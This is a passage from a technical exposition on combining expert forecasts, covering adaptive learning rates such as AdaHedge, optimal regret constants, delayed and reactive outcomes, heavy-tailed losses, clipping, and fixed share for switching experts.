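| η(t) = 2√(ln N / t) | 48.0 |
| AdaHedge, L* = 500 | 62.3 |
| AdaHedge, L* = 10 | 23.8 |

An earlier version in *Adaptive Hedge* (2011) ran exponential weights at a fixed rate until the total gap reached a set limit, then restarted at a lower rate. The later version also does not need the range of the losses as an input. Multiplying all losses by 100 multiplies G by 100 and divides the rate by 100, so the weights stay the same. The regret bound still includes a term that depends on the largest loss, and *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven, 2025) shows that this supposedly minor term can be the largest one when losses are heavy-tailed.

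AdaHedge performs poorly on some easy sequences. Suppose the first of two experts loses 1 in rounds 1 and 2, and from then on the experts take turns losing 1, beginning with the second. The second expert leads throughout, by 1 or 2. Follow the leader has a regret of at most 1, because its regret never exceeds the number of times the lead changes, but AdaHedge has a regret close to its worst-case bound. The cause is what De Rooij and colleagues call a "nasty feedback loop". The early gaps lower AdaHedge's learning rate, which spreads the weights more evenly. The more even weights produce larger gaps in later rounds, and these lower the rate further.

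Their remedy, FlipFlop, alternates between an infinite rate and AdaHedge's rate. It keeps a separate total of the mixability gap for each and switches when the current total grows too large relative to the other. Its regret is at most a constant times the smaller of follow the leader's actual regret and AdaHedge's bound. Running exponential weights over the two methods as experts would be simpler but would not give this guarantee, because it adds regret of order √T, which can be far more than the regret of either method.

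For squared loss with a known B, the forecaster does not need these adaptive rates. AdaHedge measures the gap from the mean loss and does not count the reduction in loss from averaging the forecasts, so it may lower the rate far below 1/2 even though the constant bound allows 1/2 throughout. It is more useful when B is unknown or when the experts' usual errors are much smaller than B. Ballarin and colleagues, for example, include it among the rules they use to combine forecasts of economic growth.

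### The exact optimum in the square-root regime

The bound √(T ln N / 2) is an upper limit on the regret of one algorithm, and a different algorithm might do better. Researchers have studied the best possible regret as a game between a player and an adversary who both know the number of rounds, T. In each round, the player chooses a probability for each expert and picks one at random using those probabilities, while the adversary decides which experts are right. An expert loses 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. For large T, the value of the game (the expected regret when both sides play optimally) is √T times a constant that depends only on N.

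This constant is known exactly for up to five experts. Calder and Drenska (2026) solved the case N = 5 in *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem*.

| Experts | Optimal regret / √T | Bound for exponential weights / √T | Optimal regret, T = 1,000 | Bound, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.399 | 0.589 | 12.6 | 18.6 |
| 3 | 0.532 | 0.741 | 16.8 | 23.4 |
| 4 | 0.627 | 0.833 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
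| 5 | 0.692 | 0.897 | 21.9 | 28.4 |

With two experts the optimal adversary is the fair coin from the earlier lower bound for absolute loss. The optimal player has a simple form too. Calder and Drenska obtain the player's probabilities by differentiating the value of the game with respect to the regret against each expert. For two experts and many rounds, this gives the leader the weight

Φ(lead / √(rounds left)),

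where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The weight is the probability that the leader would finish ahead if fair coin tosses decided all the remaining rounds. A lead of 10 is worth a weight of 0.62 with 1,000 rounds left and 0.84 with 100 left. Exponential weights at the fixed rate of 0.0745 gives the leader 0.68 in both cases. It reacts too strongly to an early lead and too weakly to a late one, which helps to explain the 48% difference between 12.6 and 18.6.

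With more experts, the best adversary is hard to find. Gravin, Peres and Sivan conjectured that the COMB strategy is asymptotically optimal for every N. COMB ranks the experts by their record so far and tosses a coin to decide whether those in odd or even positions are right. It is optimal for up to four experts. Calder and Drenska prove that with five experts, the adversary should set those ranked first and third against the other three. COMB does equally well only when the top two experts are tied and the next two are also tied.

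Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, prove that with six or more experts, no fixed division by rank is optimal for the adversary in every position. The best division must therefore depend on how far apart the experts are. Letting the division change with the number of rounds left does not help. Both papers include formal proofs of their main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The optimal strategy for six or more experts is still unknown.

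The October paper also narrows the range for the optimal constant. For ten experts, it implies a value between 0.81 and 1.07, so the best possible regret over 1,000 rounds is roughly between 26 and 34. As the number of experts N grows, the ratio between the optimal constant and √(ln N / 2) tends to 1. Exponential weights is therefore nearly optimal for large pools, and a better algorithm could noticeably lower the worst-case regret only for small pools.

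Exact results for unknown T are rarer. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts*, found the first optimal algorithm for this setting. With two experts, it keeps the regret below about 0.653√t at every time t, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller constant. The optimal constant for known T is 0.399, so not knowing T raises it by 64%.

This proportional increase in regret can be made to disappear as the number of experts N grows. Calder and Drenska describe an algorithm, published by Cai and colleagues in 2026, whose regret at every time t is at most √(t ln N / 2) times a factor that tends to 1. The convergence is slow, because the excess over 1 is of order √(ln ln N / ln N). If the unstated constant in front of this expression were 1, the excess would be 44% for a million experts, compared with 41% for the simple schedule 2√(ln N / t) with any number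 of experts.

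## Dependent observations, late outcomes and streams that react to forecasts

The regret bound for squared loss holds for every sequence of outcomes, so it is the same for correlated observations as for independent ones. Late outcomes raise the bound. When outcomes respond to the forecasts, the bound still holds but is less informative, because it evaluates each expert on the outcomes that occurred rather than those that would have occurred if that expert's forecasts had been used.

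### Correlated observations

Many statistical results need a correction for dependence. In the autoregressive series described earlier, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.8, so 1,000 observations determine the mean about as precisely as 111 independent ones would. Claims about future accuracy need such a correction, but the regret bound does not, because it does not rely on estimating anything about the process.

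In one example stream, the outcome is 1 for the first 24 rounds and then alternates between runs of 47 zeros and 47 ones. Over 1,000 rounds the outcome changes only 21 times, and consecutive outcomes have a correlation of about 0.96. An expert that always forecasts 0 loses 494, and one that always forecasts 1 loses 506. Exponential weights at η = 1/2 loses 463, a regret of −31. The regret never exceeds 0.52, well below the bound of 2 ln 2 = 1.39.

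These are still poor forecasts, since always forecasting 0.5 would lose only 250. If we add a third expert that starts with 1 and then repeats the previous outcome, it is wrong only at the 21 changes, so the forecaster's total loss is at most 21 + 2 ln 3 = 23.2. Dependence in the data lowers the total loss if some expert exploits it.

The experts' forecasts may depend on past outcomes and on one another, because Haussler and colleagues prove their upper bounds for a game in which an adversary chooses both the forecasts and the outcomes. Experts may therefore share data, copy each other or retrain after every round. The matching lower bound comes from independent coin tosses, so independent outcomes do not make the worst case easier.

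### Forecasts made several steps ahead

Suppose the forecaster must forecast round t knowing only the outcomes up to round t − D. The ordinary case is D = 1. For hourly electricity demand forecast a day ahead, D is 24. Some papers count the delay from zero, so a four-week-ahead forecast of weekly COVID-19 deaths in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) has a delay of 3, which is D = 4 here.

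The obvious method is to keep one set of weights and update it whenever an outcome arrives. The weights for round t then use only the losses up to round t − D, so the cancellation in the proof fails. Ballarin and colleagues therefore limit their regret bounds to one-step-ahead forecasts and say that longer horizons need a separate analysis.

Late outcomes invalidate the proof and can also make the regret itself large. On the stream above, with the two constant experts, D = 24 and η = 1/2, the forecaster has a total loss of 884 over 1,000 rounds and a regret of 390. By the time the expert that forecasts 1 has the larger weight, the outcomes have switched to 0, and the reverse happens half a cycle later. The forecast is never on the right side of 0.5, and after the first 24 rounds it is almost always on the wrong side. When outcomes arrived on time, the same rule had a regret of −31 on this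 stream.

### Interleaved copies

A simple remedy is to run D separate copies of the algorithm in rotation. With D = 24, one copy handles rounds 1, 25, 49 and so on, another handles rounds 2, 26, 50 and so on. When a copy has to forecast, the outcome of its own previous round has just arrived, so each copy plays the ordinary game. Its regret against any expert is at most (ln N)/η, and adding up the D copies gives

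regret ≤ D × (ln N)/η,

or 2D ln N at η = 1/2. For ten experts and D = 24 this is about 110. Over a year of hourly forecasts, it allows an excess of 0.013 per round.

The idea comes from *On delayed prediction of individual sequences* (Weinberger and Ordentlich, 2002), which studied predictions with finitely many options and applied the theory to loading data into computer memory in advance. *Aggregating Strategies for Long-term Forecasting* (Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev, 2018) extended the idea to expert advice.

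The copies also give a stronger guarantee than the formula suggests, because each copy's regret is bounded relative to the best expert on its own rounds. With hourly data and D = 24, each copy handles one hour of the day, so the bound of 110 also holds relative to using the best expert for each hour separately.

No method can do much better in the worst case. The 2018 paper proves this by turning any D-step forecaster into a one-step forecaster. For squared loss, the proof starts with a one-step problem of T/D rounds and repeats each round D times, keeping the expert forecasts and outcome the same. The D-step forecaster sees no outcome from a block of D identical rounds until it has made all D forecasts, so a one-step forecaster has enough information to compute those forecasts and announce their average. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of this average is at most 1/D of the D-step forecaster's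 total loss in the block. Each expert's loss in the block is D times its one-step loss. The D-step regret is therefore at least D times the one-step regret, and some sequence makes the one-step regret as large as the best possible guarantee.

Combined with the lower bound from Haussler and colleagues, this gives a worst-case regret of about (D/2) × ln N when N and T/D are large. Copies of the aggregating algorithm have exactly this bound, and copies of the plain average have a bound four times as large. The hard sequence repeats every outcome D times, so it is strongly correlated. Correlation is harmless by itself, but when outcomes change slowly, receiving them late can lead to large regret.

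### One connected set of weights

The main objection to the copies is that each ignores most of the data. After 30 days of hourly forecasts, 720 outcomes have occurred, and each copy has learned from about 30 of them. Suppose one of ten experts always forecasts 1, the others always forecast 0, and every outcome is 1. With D = 24 and η = 1/2, the 24 copies have a total regret of 77 because each has to find the good expert separately. A single set of weights has a regret of 22, of which 19 comes from the first 24 rounds, before any outcome is known.

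A single set of weights is safe if the learning rate is low enough. Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019), in *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback*, compare the delayed weights with those the forecaster would have used had every outcome arrived on time. At most D − 1 losses are missing in any round. If losses lie between 0 and 1, including the missing ones would change the total weight of any group of experts by at most η(D − 1)/4, so the mean loss changes by no more than that. Adding this to the general bound for the mean loss gives

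regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8 + η(D − 1)T/4.

The best rate is √(8 ln N / ((2D − 1)T)), and the regret is then at most

√((2D − 1) × T × ln N / 2).

By Jensen's inequality, this bound also covers the squared loss of the average forecast. For ten experts and D = 24, the bound is 233 after 1,000 rounds and 688 after a year of hourly forecasts, while the bound for the copies is 110 in both cases. The 2018 paper already had a bound of order √T for the connected method, but with an extra factor of √N.

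The next table compares the methods on the slowly alternating stream with its two constant experts.

| Method, T = 1,000 | Total loss | Regret | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes on time, η = 1/2 | 463 | −31 | 1.4 |
| D = 24, one set of weights, η = 1/2 | 884 | 390 | none of use |
| D = 24, one set of weights, η = 0.011 | 283 | −211 | 128 |
| D = 24, 24 copies, η = 1/2 | 321 | −173 | 33 |

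The slow connected method does best here because its forecasts stay near 0.5, which suits this stream. Its weaker bound does not show that it is worse, because the proof assumes that the missing losses are as harmful as possible in every round. The proof also bounds the mean loss, which ignores how much averaging reduces the forecaster's loss.

In the 2019 paper's simulations on random data, the connected method had lower regret than the copies, and its advantage grew with the average delay. Four experts had losses of 0 or 1, drawn independently with fixed probabilities, over 10,000 rounds. The delays were random with averages of up to 250 rounds, and the connected method used a correspondingly lower learning rate. The connected method did better because the exponents in its weights have the same expected values as those in the copies' weights, but come from more observations and vary less.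 This argument requires independent losses, and Korotin and colleagues note that the copies may do better on adversarial data.

The copies also make the weights hard to interpret. Consecutive rounds use weights from different copies, so a plot of an expert's weight over time looks like noise. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) uses a related method with separate weights for each horizon from 1 to 24 months. Each horizon's weights stay equal until its first loss is known, which takes two years for the 24-month horizon.

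When an outcome arrives late, an expert may have retrained since it issued its forecast, but the forecaster must score the forecast it used at the time. The method in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) therefore stores every expert's forecast when it is made and scores the stored forecasts when the outcome arrives, so retraining affects only later forecasts.

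Some applications need forecasts for a whole window, such as each of the next 24 hours. Older forecasts for the same hours are still available, and they may be more robust if the latest data contain an outlier. Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2017), in *Long-Term Online Smoothing Prediction Using Expert Advice*, treat each expert's set of forecasts from each past round as a separate expert. For windows of d rounds, their regret bound is (d/η) × (ln N + 2 ln(T − d + 1)), with the loss averaged over each window. With ten experts, d = 24 and a year of hourly data, the bound for the aggregating algorithm at η = 2 is 245. Nearly 90% of this comes from the term with T, which is there because the algorithm doesn't know in advance which past round produced the best forecasts.

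### Recent work on delayed feedback

Recent algorithms avoid separate copies and still have regret that grows only logarithmically with T. Qiu, Esposito and Zhang (2025), in *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback*, gave the first such result for exp-concave losses. Their algorithm chooses a list of n numbers in each round and competes with the best fixed list. If the numbers are the weights of N experts, then n = N and the comparison is with the best mixture, a harder standard than the best single expert. The regret is of order

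n ln T + min(d × n ln T, √S),

where d is the longest delay and S is the sum of all delays, with delays counted from zero.

A single very late outcome can make d large. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) replaces d with the largest number of outcomes missing at the same time. If one outcome arrives 900 rounds late and all others are on time, the longest delay is 900, but at most one outcome is missing at any time. For forecasts with a fixed horizon, both numbers are D − 1, so the change brings no improvement.

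The 2026 paper also introduces Delayed ML-Prod, which combines experts directly. When a late loss arrives, the weights have usually changed since the forecast, and applying the loss to the current weights would break the cancellation in the proof. The algorithm therefore reserves a share of the weights used for each pending forecast and applies the late loss to that share. Its regret against an expert depends on the squared differences between the algorithm's and the expert's losses, measured with a linear approximation, and on how many outcomes are missing. The regret is small if the algorithm and the expert perform almost equally well in most rounds. Unlike the copies, neither of these algorithms has a regret bound independent of T.

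### When outcomes respond to the forecast

A published forecast can change what it predicts. Suppose a bus company sets its fares according to the previous day's demand forecast. When it expects few passengers, it raises fares to cover its costs, and higher fares drive passengers away. Let demand be a number between 0 and 1, with

demand today = 1.5 × (yesterday's forecast) − 0.25

and a demand of 0.5 on the first day. Expert A always forecasts 0.5 and expert B always forecasts 0.2. The company combines them with exponential weights at η = 1/2.

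The first combined forecast is 0.35, so demand on the second day is 0.275, much closer to B's forecast than to A's. Weight moves to B, the combined forecast falls, and demand falls further. Eventually the company forecasts 0.2 every day and demand is 0.05. The table shows the total losses after 1,000 days.

| | Loss on the demand that occurred | Loss if the company had always followed this expert |
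|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 196 | 0 |
| Expert B | 21.4 | 22.6 |
| Company | 21.8 | |

The company's regret is 0.4, within the bound of 1.39. The proof allows outcomes to depend on the forecasts, so the bound holds for the demand that actually occurred. But it does not show what would have happened if the company had followed A. A's forecasts of 0.5 would have kept fares down and demand at 0.5, so A would have been right every day.

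Tomorrow's temperature does not depend on the forecast, so an expert's loss in the regret formula is the loss that the forecaster would have had by following that expert. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this interpretation fails when the stream reacts to earlier decisions. Regret then describes an impossible situation in which the forecaster follows the expert but the stream still reacts to the decisions the forecaster actually made. An algorithm can even achieve low regret by provoking outcomes that "make its competitors look bad". *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds no natural interpretation of ordinary regret in this setting.

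### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues propose a different measure, called policy regret. It is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss it would have had by following the best single expert from the first round, with the stream reacting to that expert's forecasts. If the stream does not react, policy regret equals ordinary regret. For the bus company, policy regret is 21.8 after 1,000 days and grows by 0.0225 a day.

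No algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than T if the stream may react in any way. The proof by Arora and colleagues uses only the first decision. Suppose the algorithm picks one of N experts per round, possibly at random. At least one expert, A, has a probability q ≥ 1/N of being picked first. The stream gives every expert a loss of 1 in all later rounds if the first choice was A, and a loss of 0 otherwise. The algorithm's expected loss is q × (T − 1), while following any other expert from the start would have given a total loss of 0. Ordinary regret is zero because all experts have the same loss in every round.

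The same idea works against a forecaster that announces averages. Let one expert always forecast 0 and another always forecast 1. The forecaster's first forecast cannot match both, so suppose it is not 0. If the first forecast is 0, every outcome in the stream is 0. Otherwise, a fair coin decides every outcome after the first round. The forecaster then loses at least 1/4 per round on average, so its policy regret over 1,000 rounds is about 250 or more. Exponential weights at η = 1/2 would still have an ordinary regret of at most 1.39. Observing all the experts' losses does not help, because the first forecast has a permanent effect and the forecaster gets no warning before making it.

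A guarantee becomes possible if the stream reacts only to recent decisions. Arora and colleagues assume that each loss depends only on the current decision and the previous m decisions. For the bus company, m is 1. Their method divides the rounds into batches and follows one expert throughout each batch. Choices made before a batch affect only its first m rounds, so the remaining rounds show how the stream responds to the chosen expert. The method learns only from the expert it follows, because it cannot observe how the stream would have reacted to the others.

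If the underlying algorithm has ordinary regret R(J) over J rounds, batches of length b give a policy regret of at most

b × R(T/b) + mT/b + b,

provided that b exceeds m. Longer batches reduce the effect of old decisions but leave fewer opportunities to learn. With an ordinary regret of order √J, the best batch length is of order T^(1/3) and the policy regret is of order T^(2/3).

This guarantee is much weaker than the bound for ordinary regret. With two experts, m = 1 and the constants in the paper, the policy regret over a million rounds is at most about 43,000, or 0.043 per round. The bus company's average daily loss is only 0.0225 higher if it always follows B than if it always follows A, so the guarantee would rule out staying with B only after about 7 million days.

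## When errors have no known bound

For squared loss, the regret bound is 2B² ln N, where B is the width of the interval that holds all forecasts and outcomes. This bound is constant only if B is constant, and many series have no fixed limits.

In one example, ten experts each forecast a fixed number within the range covered by the random walk described earlier, with shocks uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. The width of that range grows like √T, averaging about 2.9 over 1,000 rounds and 92 over a million. Its square averages 0.0092 × T, so 2B² ln N averages 0.0185 × T × ln N. For ten experts, this is 0.043 per round, however long the walk lasts.

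The bound is much smaller than the loss of the best fixed number, which averages about 0.56 per round over 1,000 rounds and 556 per round over a million. But the bound no longer implies that regret per round tends to zero. The forecaster would also have to know the range of the walk in advance to set η.

### Which errors have to be bounded

The proof requires a bound on the experts' errors but not on the series. If no expert ever misses by more than E, the proof holds with η = 1/(2E²), and the regret is at most 2E² ln N.

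Suppose ten other experts forecast the same walk by taking its last value and adding a correction between −0.1 and 0.1. None of them can miss by more than 0.2, so the regret is at most 0.08 × ln 10 = 0.18 over any number of rounds. For the experts that forecast fixed numbers, the bound was about 43,000 over a million rounds.

A trend is harmless for the same reason, if all the experts follow it. If a series rises by 1 each round and every expert extrapolates the rise to within 1, the bound is 2 ln N. But if one of ten experts always forecasts the starting level, it misses by 100 in round 100, and the formula gives a bound of 46,000. In practice this expert has little effect on the combined forecast, because at η = 1/2 its weight is negligible after five rounds.

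An expert that earns a large weight and then makes a large error is more dangerous. Suppose every outcome is 0, expert A always forecasts 0.5, and expert B forecasts 0 for 99 rounds and 20 in round 100. With η = 1/2, B holds almost all the weight by round 100, so the combined forecast is also about 20. The forecaster's total loss is about 400, compared with 25 for A, so its regret is about 375.

The safe rate for errors of up to 20 is 1/800. At that rate the forecaster announces 10.4 in round 100 and ends with a regret of 89, within the bound of 800 × ln 2 = 555. However, the rate has to be this low even if only one expert might miss by 20, and that slows the learning about all the others. After 99 perfect forecasts, B's weight has risen only from 0.50 to 0.51.

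### Gaussian errors

Errors often have no strict limit even when large ones are rare. Suppose each outcome is a level plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and all the experts forecast close to the level. The largest of T errors is then about σ√(2 ln T). Using this value for E gives

safe learning rate ≈ 1/(4σ² ln T),

regret bound ≈ 4σ² × ln T × ln N.

The next table uses σ = 1 and ten experts.

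| Rounds | Largest error | Safe η | Regret bound | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.03 | 0.054 | 42 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 0.027 | 85 | 0.0085 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26 | 0.018 | 127 | 0.00013 |

The bound now grows with T, but slowly enough that the bound per round still tends to zero. No fixed learning rate is safe forever, because an error eventually exceeds any given limit. But over a million rounds, setting η for errors of up to 6σ raises the bound only from 127 to 166, and the chance that any error exceeds that limit is about 0.2%. That probability depends on an assumption about the noise, which the individual-sequence guarantee did not require.

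A record error costs less in its own round than its square suggests, because the experts suffer it too. If the best expert misses by R and the forecaster misses by R + d in the same direction, the forecaster's extra loss is

(R + d)² − R² = 2Rd + d².

For R = 5.26 and d = 0.5, the forecaster loses 5.5 more than the best expert, which itself loses 27.7. If the noise had gone the other way, the forecaster would have lost 5.0 less than that expert. An extreme outcome therefore adds to the regret in proportion to its size, whereas an extreme forecast with most of the weight adds its full square.

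The record also shifts the weights. Suppose two experts' forecasts are 1 apart and they miss by 5.26 and 6.26. At η = 1/2, this round multiplies the ratio of the closer expert's weight to the other's by about 320, compared with 1.23 at the safe rate of 0.018.

Some distributions produce much larger records. Moulin and colleagues construct outcomes that are almost always moderate but jump to √T or −√T with a total probability of 1/T per round. In the simplest version, with T = 1,000, the outcome is 0 except for jumps of about 32, which occur on average once in a thousand rounds. The mean squared outcome is only 1, but the largest squared outcome over the run averages 632. For ten experts that forecast near 0, the constant bound becomes 2 × 632 × ln 10, or about 2,900. This bound is useless because always forecasting 0 has an expected total loss of only 1,000.

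### Clipping the forecasts

If the forecaster knows an interval that will contain the outcomes, it can move any forecast that falls outside the interval to the nearest edge before averaging. This never increases an expert's squared loss. A forecast above the upper edge is too high for every possible outcome, so lowering it to the edge brings it closer to all of them. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) calls this adjustment the standard clipping device.

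When forecasts are clipped to an interval of width B and η = 1/(2B²), the regret against the unclipped experts is at most 2B² ln N, however far their forecasts fall outside the interval. *Adaptive and optimal online linear regression on ℓ¹-balls* uses the same rate for clipped forecasts, written as 1/(8Y²) for outcomes between −Y and Y. In the example with A and B, clipping to the interval from 0 to 1 at η = 1/2 reduces the forecaster's total loss from 400 to 1.4.

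The interval can change from round to round. On the random walk, the next value is known to lie within 0.1 of the last one, so the forecaster can clip the ten fixed numbers to that band, which is 0.2 wide. Its regret against the original, unclipped numbers is then at most 0.18 over any number of rounds.

Clipping makes accurate forecasts worse when an outcome falls outside the interval. If the upper edge is 30 degrees and the temperature reaches 34, clipping changes an expert's correct forecast of 34 to 30, giving it a squared error of 16. A wider interval makes this less likely but raises the regret bound in proportion to B².

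### Clipping to the range seen so far

A forecaster who does not know the range can use the largest absolute outcome so far. In *Sparsity regret bounds for individual sequences in online linear regression* (2011), the algorithm clips each forecast to lie between −Y(t) and Y(t), where Y(t) is the largest absolute outcome before round t, and sets η(t) = 1/(8Y(t)²). The paper studies linear regression, but the argument also covers N separate experts with equal starting weights. If Y is the largest absolute outcome of the whole run, the regret is at most

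8Y² ln N + 5Y².

The first term is the bound for a forecaster who knew Y from the start, and the second is the amount added when Y is unknown. For temperatures between −10 and 30 degrees, measured as differences from 10 degrees, Y is 20. With ten experts, the first term is then 7,370 squared degrees and the second is 2,000.

Mayo, Hadiji and van Erven (2022), in *Scale-free Unconstrained Online Learning for Curved Losses*, also clip the outcomes, using a trick they credit to Ashok Cutkosky. When an outcome falls outside the range seen so far, their algorithm updates the weights as if the outcome were at the edge of that range. Each such outcome then adds at most a constant times the increase in Y(t)² to the regret, and these increases add up to Y². Their loss is half the squared error; for the full squared error, clipping adds at most 4Y² to the regret in total. Rescaling all the data rescales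 the forecasts by the same factor, so the choice of units does not matter.

The bound depends on the choice of zero. A series that moves between 1,000 and 1,001 has Y = 1,001, which makes the bound for ten experts over 18 million. Subtracting the previous outcome from both the forecasts and the new outcome fixes this. It leaves every error unchanged, and Y becomes the largest change from one round to the next (apart from the first round, which needs a rough starting level).

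Neither method helps if the outcomes themselves are heavy-tailed. In the example with rare jumps, Y² still averages 632 after 1,000 rounds, and the bound is even larger because the forecaster doesn't know Y.

### Learning rates that follow the observed losses

A different approach sets the learning rate from the experts' losses instead of the outcomes. Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2006), in *Improved second-order bounds for prediction with expert advice*, track two quantities. One is the spread, the difference between the largest and smallest loss of any expert in the same round. The other is V, the total variance of the experts' losses under the current weights, as in AdaHedge's bound. Their learning rate is

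η(t) = min{ 1/E(t−1), 1.07 × √(ln N / V(t−1)) },

where E(t−1) is the largest spread so far, rounded up to a power of 2. If E now stands for the largest spread in the whole run, the regret of the mean loss is at most

4√(V ln N) + 4E ln N + 6E.

Such a bound is called second-order because its main term depends on squared losses. The forecaster requires neither the range of the losses nor T as input, and it never restarts.

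The learning rate is too high in rounds where the spread exceeds E(t−1), so the proof bounds those rounds separately. In each of them, as in any other round, the gap between the mean loss and the exponential mixture is at most that round's spread. E(t) at least doubles whenever it changes, so the gaps in these rounds are bounded by a geometric series and add up to at most 4E.

Under squared loss, the spread can be much smaller than the losses. In the Gaussian example, the two experts that missed by 5.26 and 6.26 had losses of 27.7 and 39.2, but the spread was only 11.5. An outcome that gives all experts the same loss does not affect the learning rate.

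The bound also holds for the average forecast, but it doesn't account for the reduction in loss from averaging. If the spread is 1 in each of 1,000 rounds, the bound for ten experts is 111. If the forecaster knew that no expert's error would exceed 1, the bound would be 4.6. AdaHedge adapts to the range in a similar way, with smaller constants.

As with AdaHedge, the terms that depend on the largest losses can dominate. Suppose there are ten experts, and the spread is 0.1 in 999 rounds and 100 in one round. The main term is then at most 304, while the other two terms add 1,521.

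### Heavy-tailed losses

Moulin and colleagues tested whether this weakness is real or only a feature of the proofs. Their simulations used pools of 15 to 135 experts. In each pool, one expert's loss was lower than the others' by 1 per round on average, and every expert's loss occasionally jumped up or down by about 70 to 600, depending on the size of the pool. AdaHedge and exponential weights with an adaptive rate had considerably higher regret than the new algorithms. When the jumps were only 2, these two methods performed about as well as the new ones.

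The new algorithms give each expert its own learning rate and skip an expert's update when its loss is too far from the mean loss. Suppose that in every round, given the past, the second moment of each expert's loss (the mean of its square) is at most θ. Then the expected regret of the mean loss is at most of order √(θT ln N). The largest loss no longer appears in this bound, and the algorithms do not need θ as an input.

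In October 2026, Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, weakened the moment assumption. For some ε above 0 and at most 1, the mean of |loss|^(1+ε) must be at most θ for every expert in every round, given the past. Their algorithm requires neither ε nor θ, and its expected regret for the mean loss is of order

(θT)^(1/(1+ε)) × (ln N)^(ε/(1+ε)).

At ε = 1, this is again the square-root rate. For a million rounds, ten experts and θ = 1, the expression is about 1,500 at ε = 1 and 13,200 at ε = 1/2, excluding the theorem's unspecified constants. As ε approaches 0, the bound becomes proportional to T.

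They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate. In their hard case, one expert never loses and each of the others occasionally incurs a very large loss. The forecaster can rule out any expert that has incurred a loss but cannot tell the remaining experts apart, so it has to wait for the rare losses.

The earlier algorithms fall short of this rate when ε is below 1. They leave a huge loss out of the update but still add its square to the total that sets the learning rate, which makes the learning rate too small afterwards. Shibukawa and Ito square only the small deviations and count large ones by their absolute size.

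For forecasters who announce averages, the assumption on the losses places a stronger requirement on the errors. The loss is the squared error, so a bound on its second moment requires a bound on the error's fourth moment. If the outcomes follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a finite variance but no finite third moment, the assumption holds only for ε below 1/2, and the bound grows slightly faster than T^(2/3).

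Moulin and colleagues have a separate result for the squared loss of the average forecast, and it needs only a finite second moment of the outcomes. If all forecasts lie between −Y and Y and the mean squared outcome is at most M in every round, given the past, the expected regret is of order

(Y² + M) × ln(N × T).

This bound covers both the t distribution and the example with rare jumps, and the forecaster does not need to know M. The bound grows logarithmically, but the constants in the proof are large. With ten experts and Y = M = 1, it takes about 270,000 rounds for the bound to fall below 1 per round, which is the most that always forecasting 0 can lose on average.

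## When the best expert changes

A regret bound compares the forecaster with a single expert followed from beginning to end, so it guarantees little when no expert is good throughout. Suppose one expert always forecasts 0, another always forecasts 1, and the outcome is 0 for 100 rounds and then 1 for 100 rounds. Exponential weights at η = 1/2 soon puts almost all the weight on the first expert and loses only 0.5 before the outcome changes. By then the first expert has lost nothing and the second has lost 100, so the second expert's weight is exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², times the first's.

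After the break, each round multiplies this ratio by exp(1/2), and the weights become equal only after another 100 rounds. The forecast stays close to 0 until the last few of those rounds, so the forecaster loses 98.0 in the second half. Its total loss is 98.5, slightly below the 100 that each expert loses, so its regret is −1.5, which is within the guarantee of at most 1.4. Always forecasting 0.5 would have given a loss of 50, and switching experts once, after round 100, would have given a loss of 0.

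A higher learning rate does not speed up the recovery, because for any η the two weights are equal only when the total losses are equal. A longer first period slows the recovery. After 1,000 rounds of zeros, the second expert would need 1,000 rounds of ones to catch up.

### Regret against a sequence of experts

A more demanding comparison uses a sequence of experts, one for each round. A switch is a round whose expert differs from the previous round's, so a sequence with m switches divides the T rounds into m + 1 blocks. Regret against such a sequence is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of following the sequence. In the example, exponential weights has a regret of 98.5 against the best sequence with one switch.

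The forecaster could treat each sequence of experts with m switches as a single expert. There are N choices for the first expert and N − 1 for the new expert at each switch, and the switches can fall in any m of the T − 1 gaps between rounds. For two experts, 200 rounds and one switch, this gives 2 × 1 × 199 = 398 sequences. Exponential weights over these sequences with η = 1/2 has a regret of at most 2 ln 398 ≈ 12.0 against the best of them.

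With ten experts, 1,000 rounds and ten switches, the bound is only 156, but there are about 10³⁴ sequences, too many for any computer to store a weight for each.

### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, found a method that needs only one weight per expert. Their algorithm, fixed share, adds one step to exponential weights. The forecaster chooses a learning rate η and a share α between 0 and 1, starts with weights of 1/N, and forecasts the weighted average as before. After the outcome of round t it updates the weights in two steps:

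1. The loss step applies the usual exponential update to each weight w(i,t) and gives v(i,t).
2. The share step takes the fraction α of all the weight and divides it equally among the N experts, so that w(i,t+1) = (1 − α) × v(i,t) + α/N.

No expert's weight can then fall below α/N. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) analyse this form in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*. In the original form, each expert gives its share only to the other N − 1 experts, which changes the constants slightly.

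The bound follows from an imaginary random process that names the experts. It picks the first expert at random. Before each later round, it keeps the current expert with probability 1 − α, and otherwise picks again from all N. A particular sequence with m switches then has a probability of at least

(1/N) × (α/N)ᵐ × (1 − α)^(T−1−m).

Suppose the forecaster runs exponential weights over all possible sequences and uses these probabilities as starting weights. By the earlier bound for unequal starting weights, its regret against a sequence with starting weight q is at most (1/η) × ln(1/q). For any sequence with m switches, this gives

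regret ≤ (1/η) × [(m + 1) × ln N + m × ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − m) × ln(1/(1 − α))].

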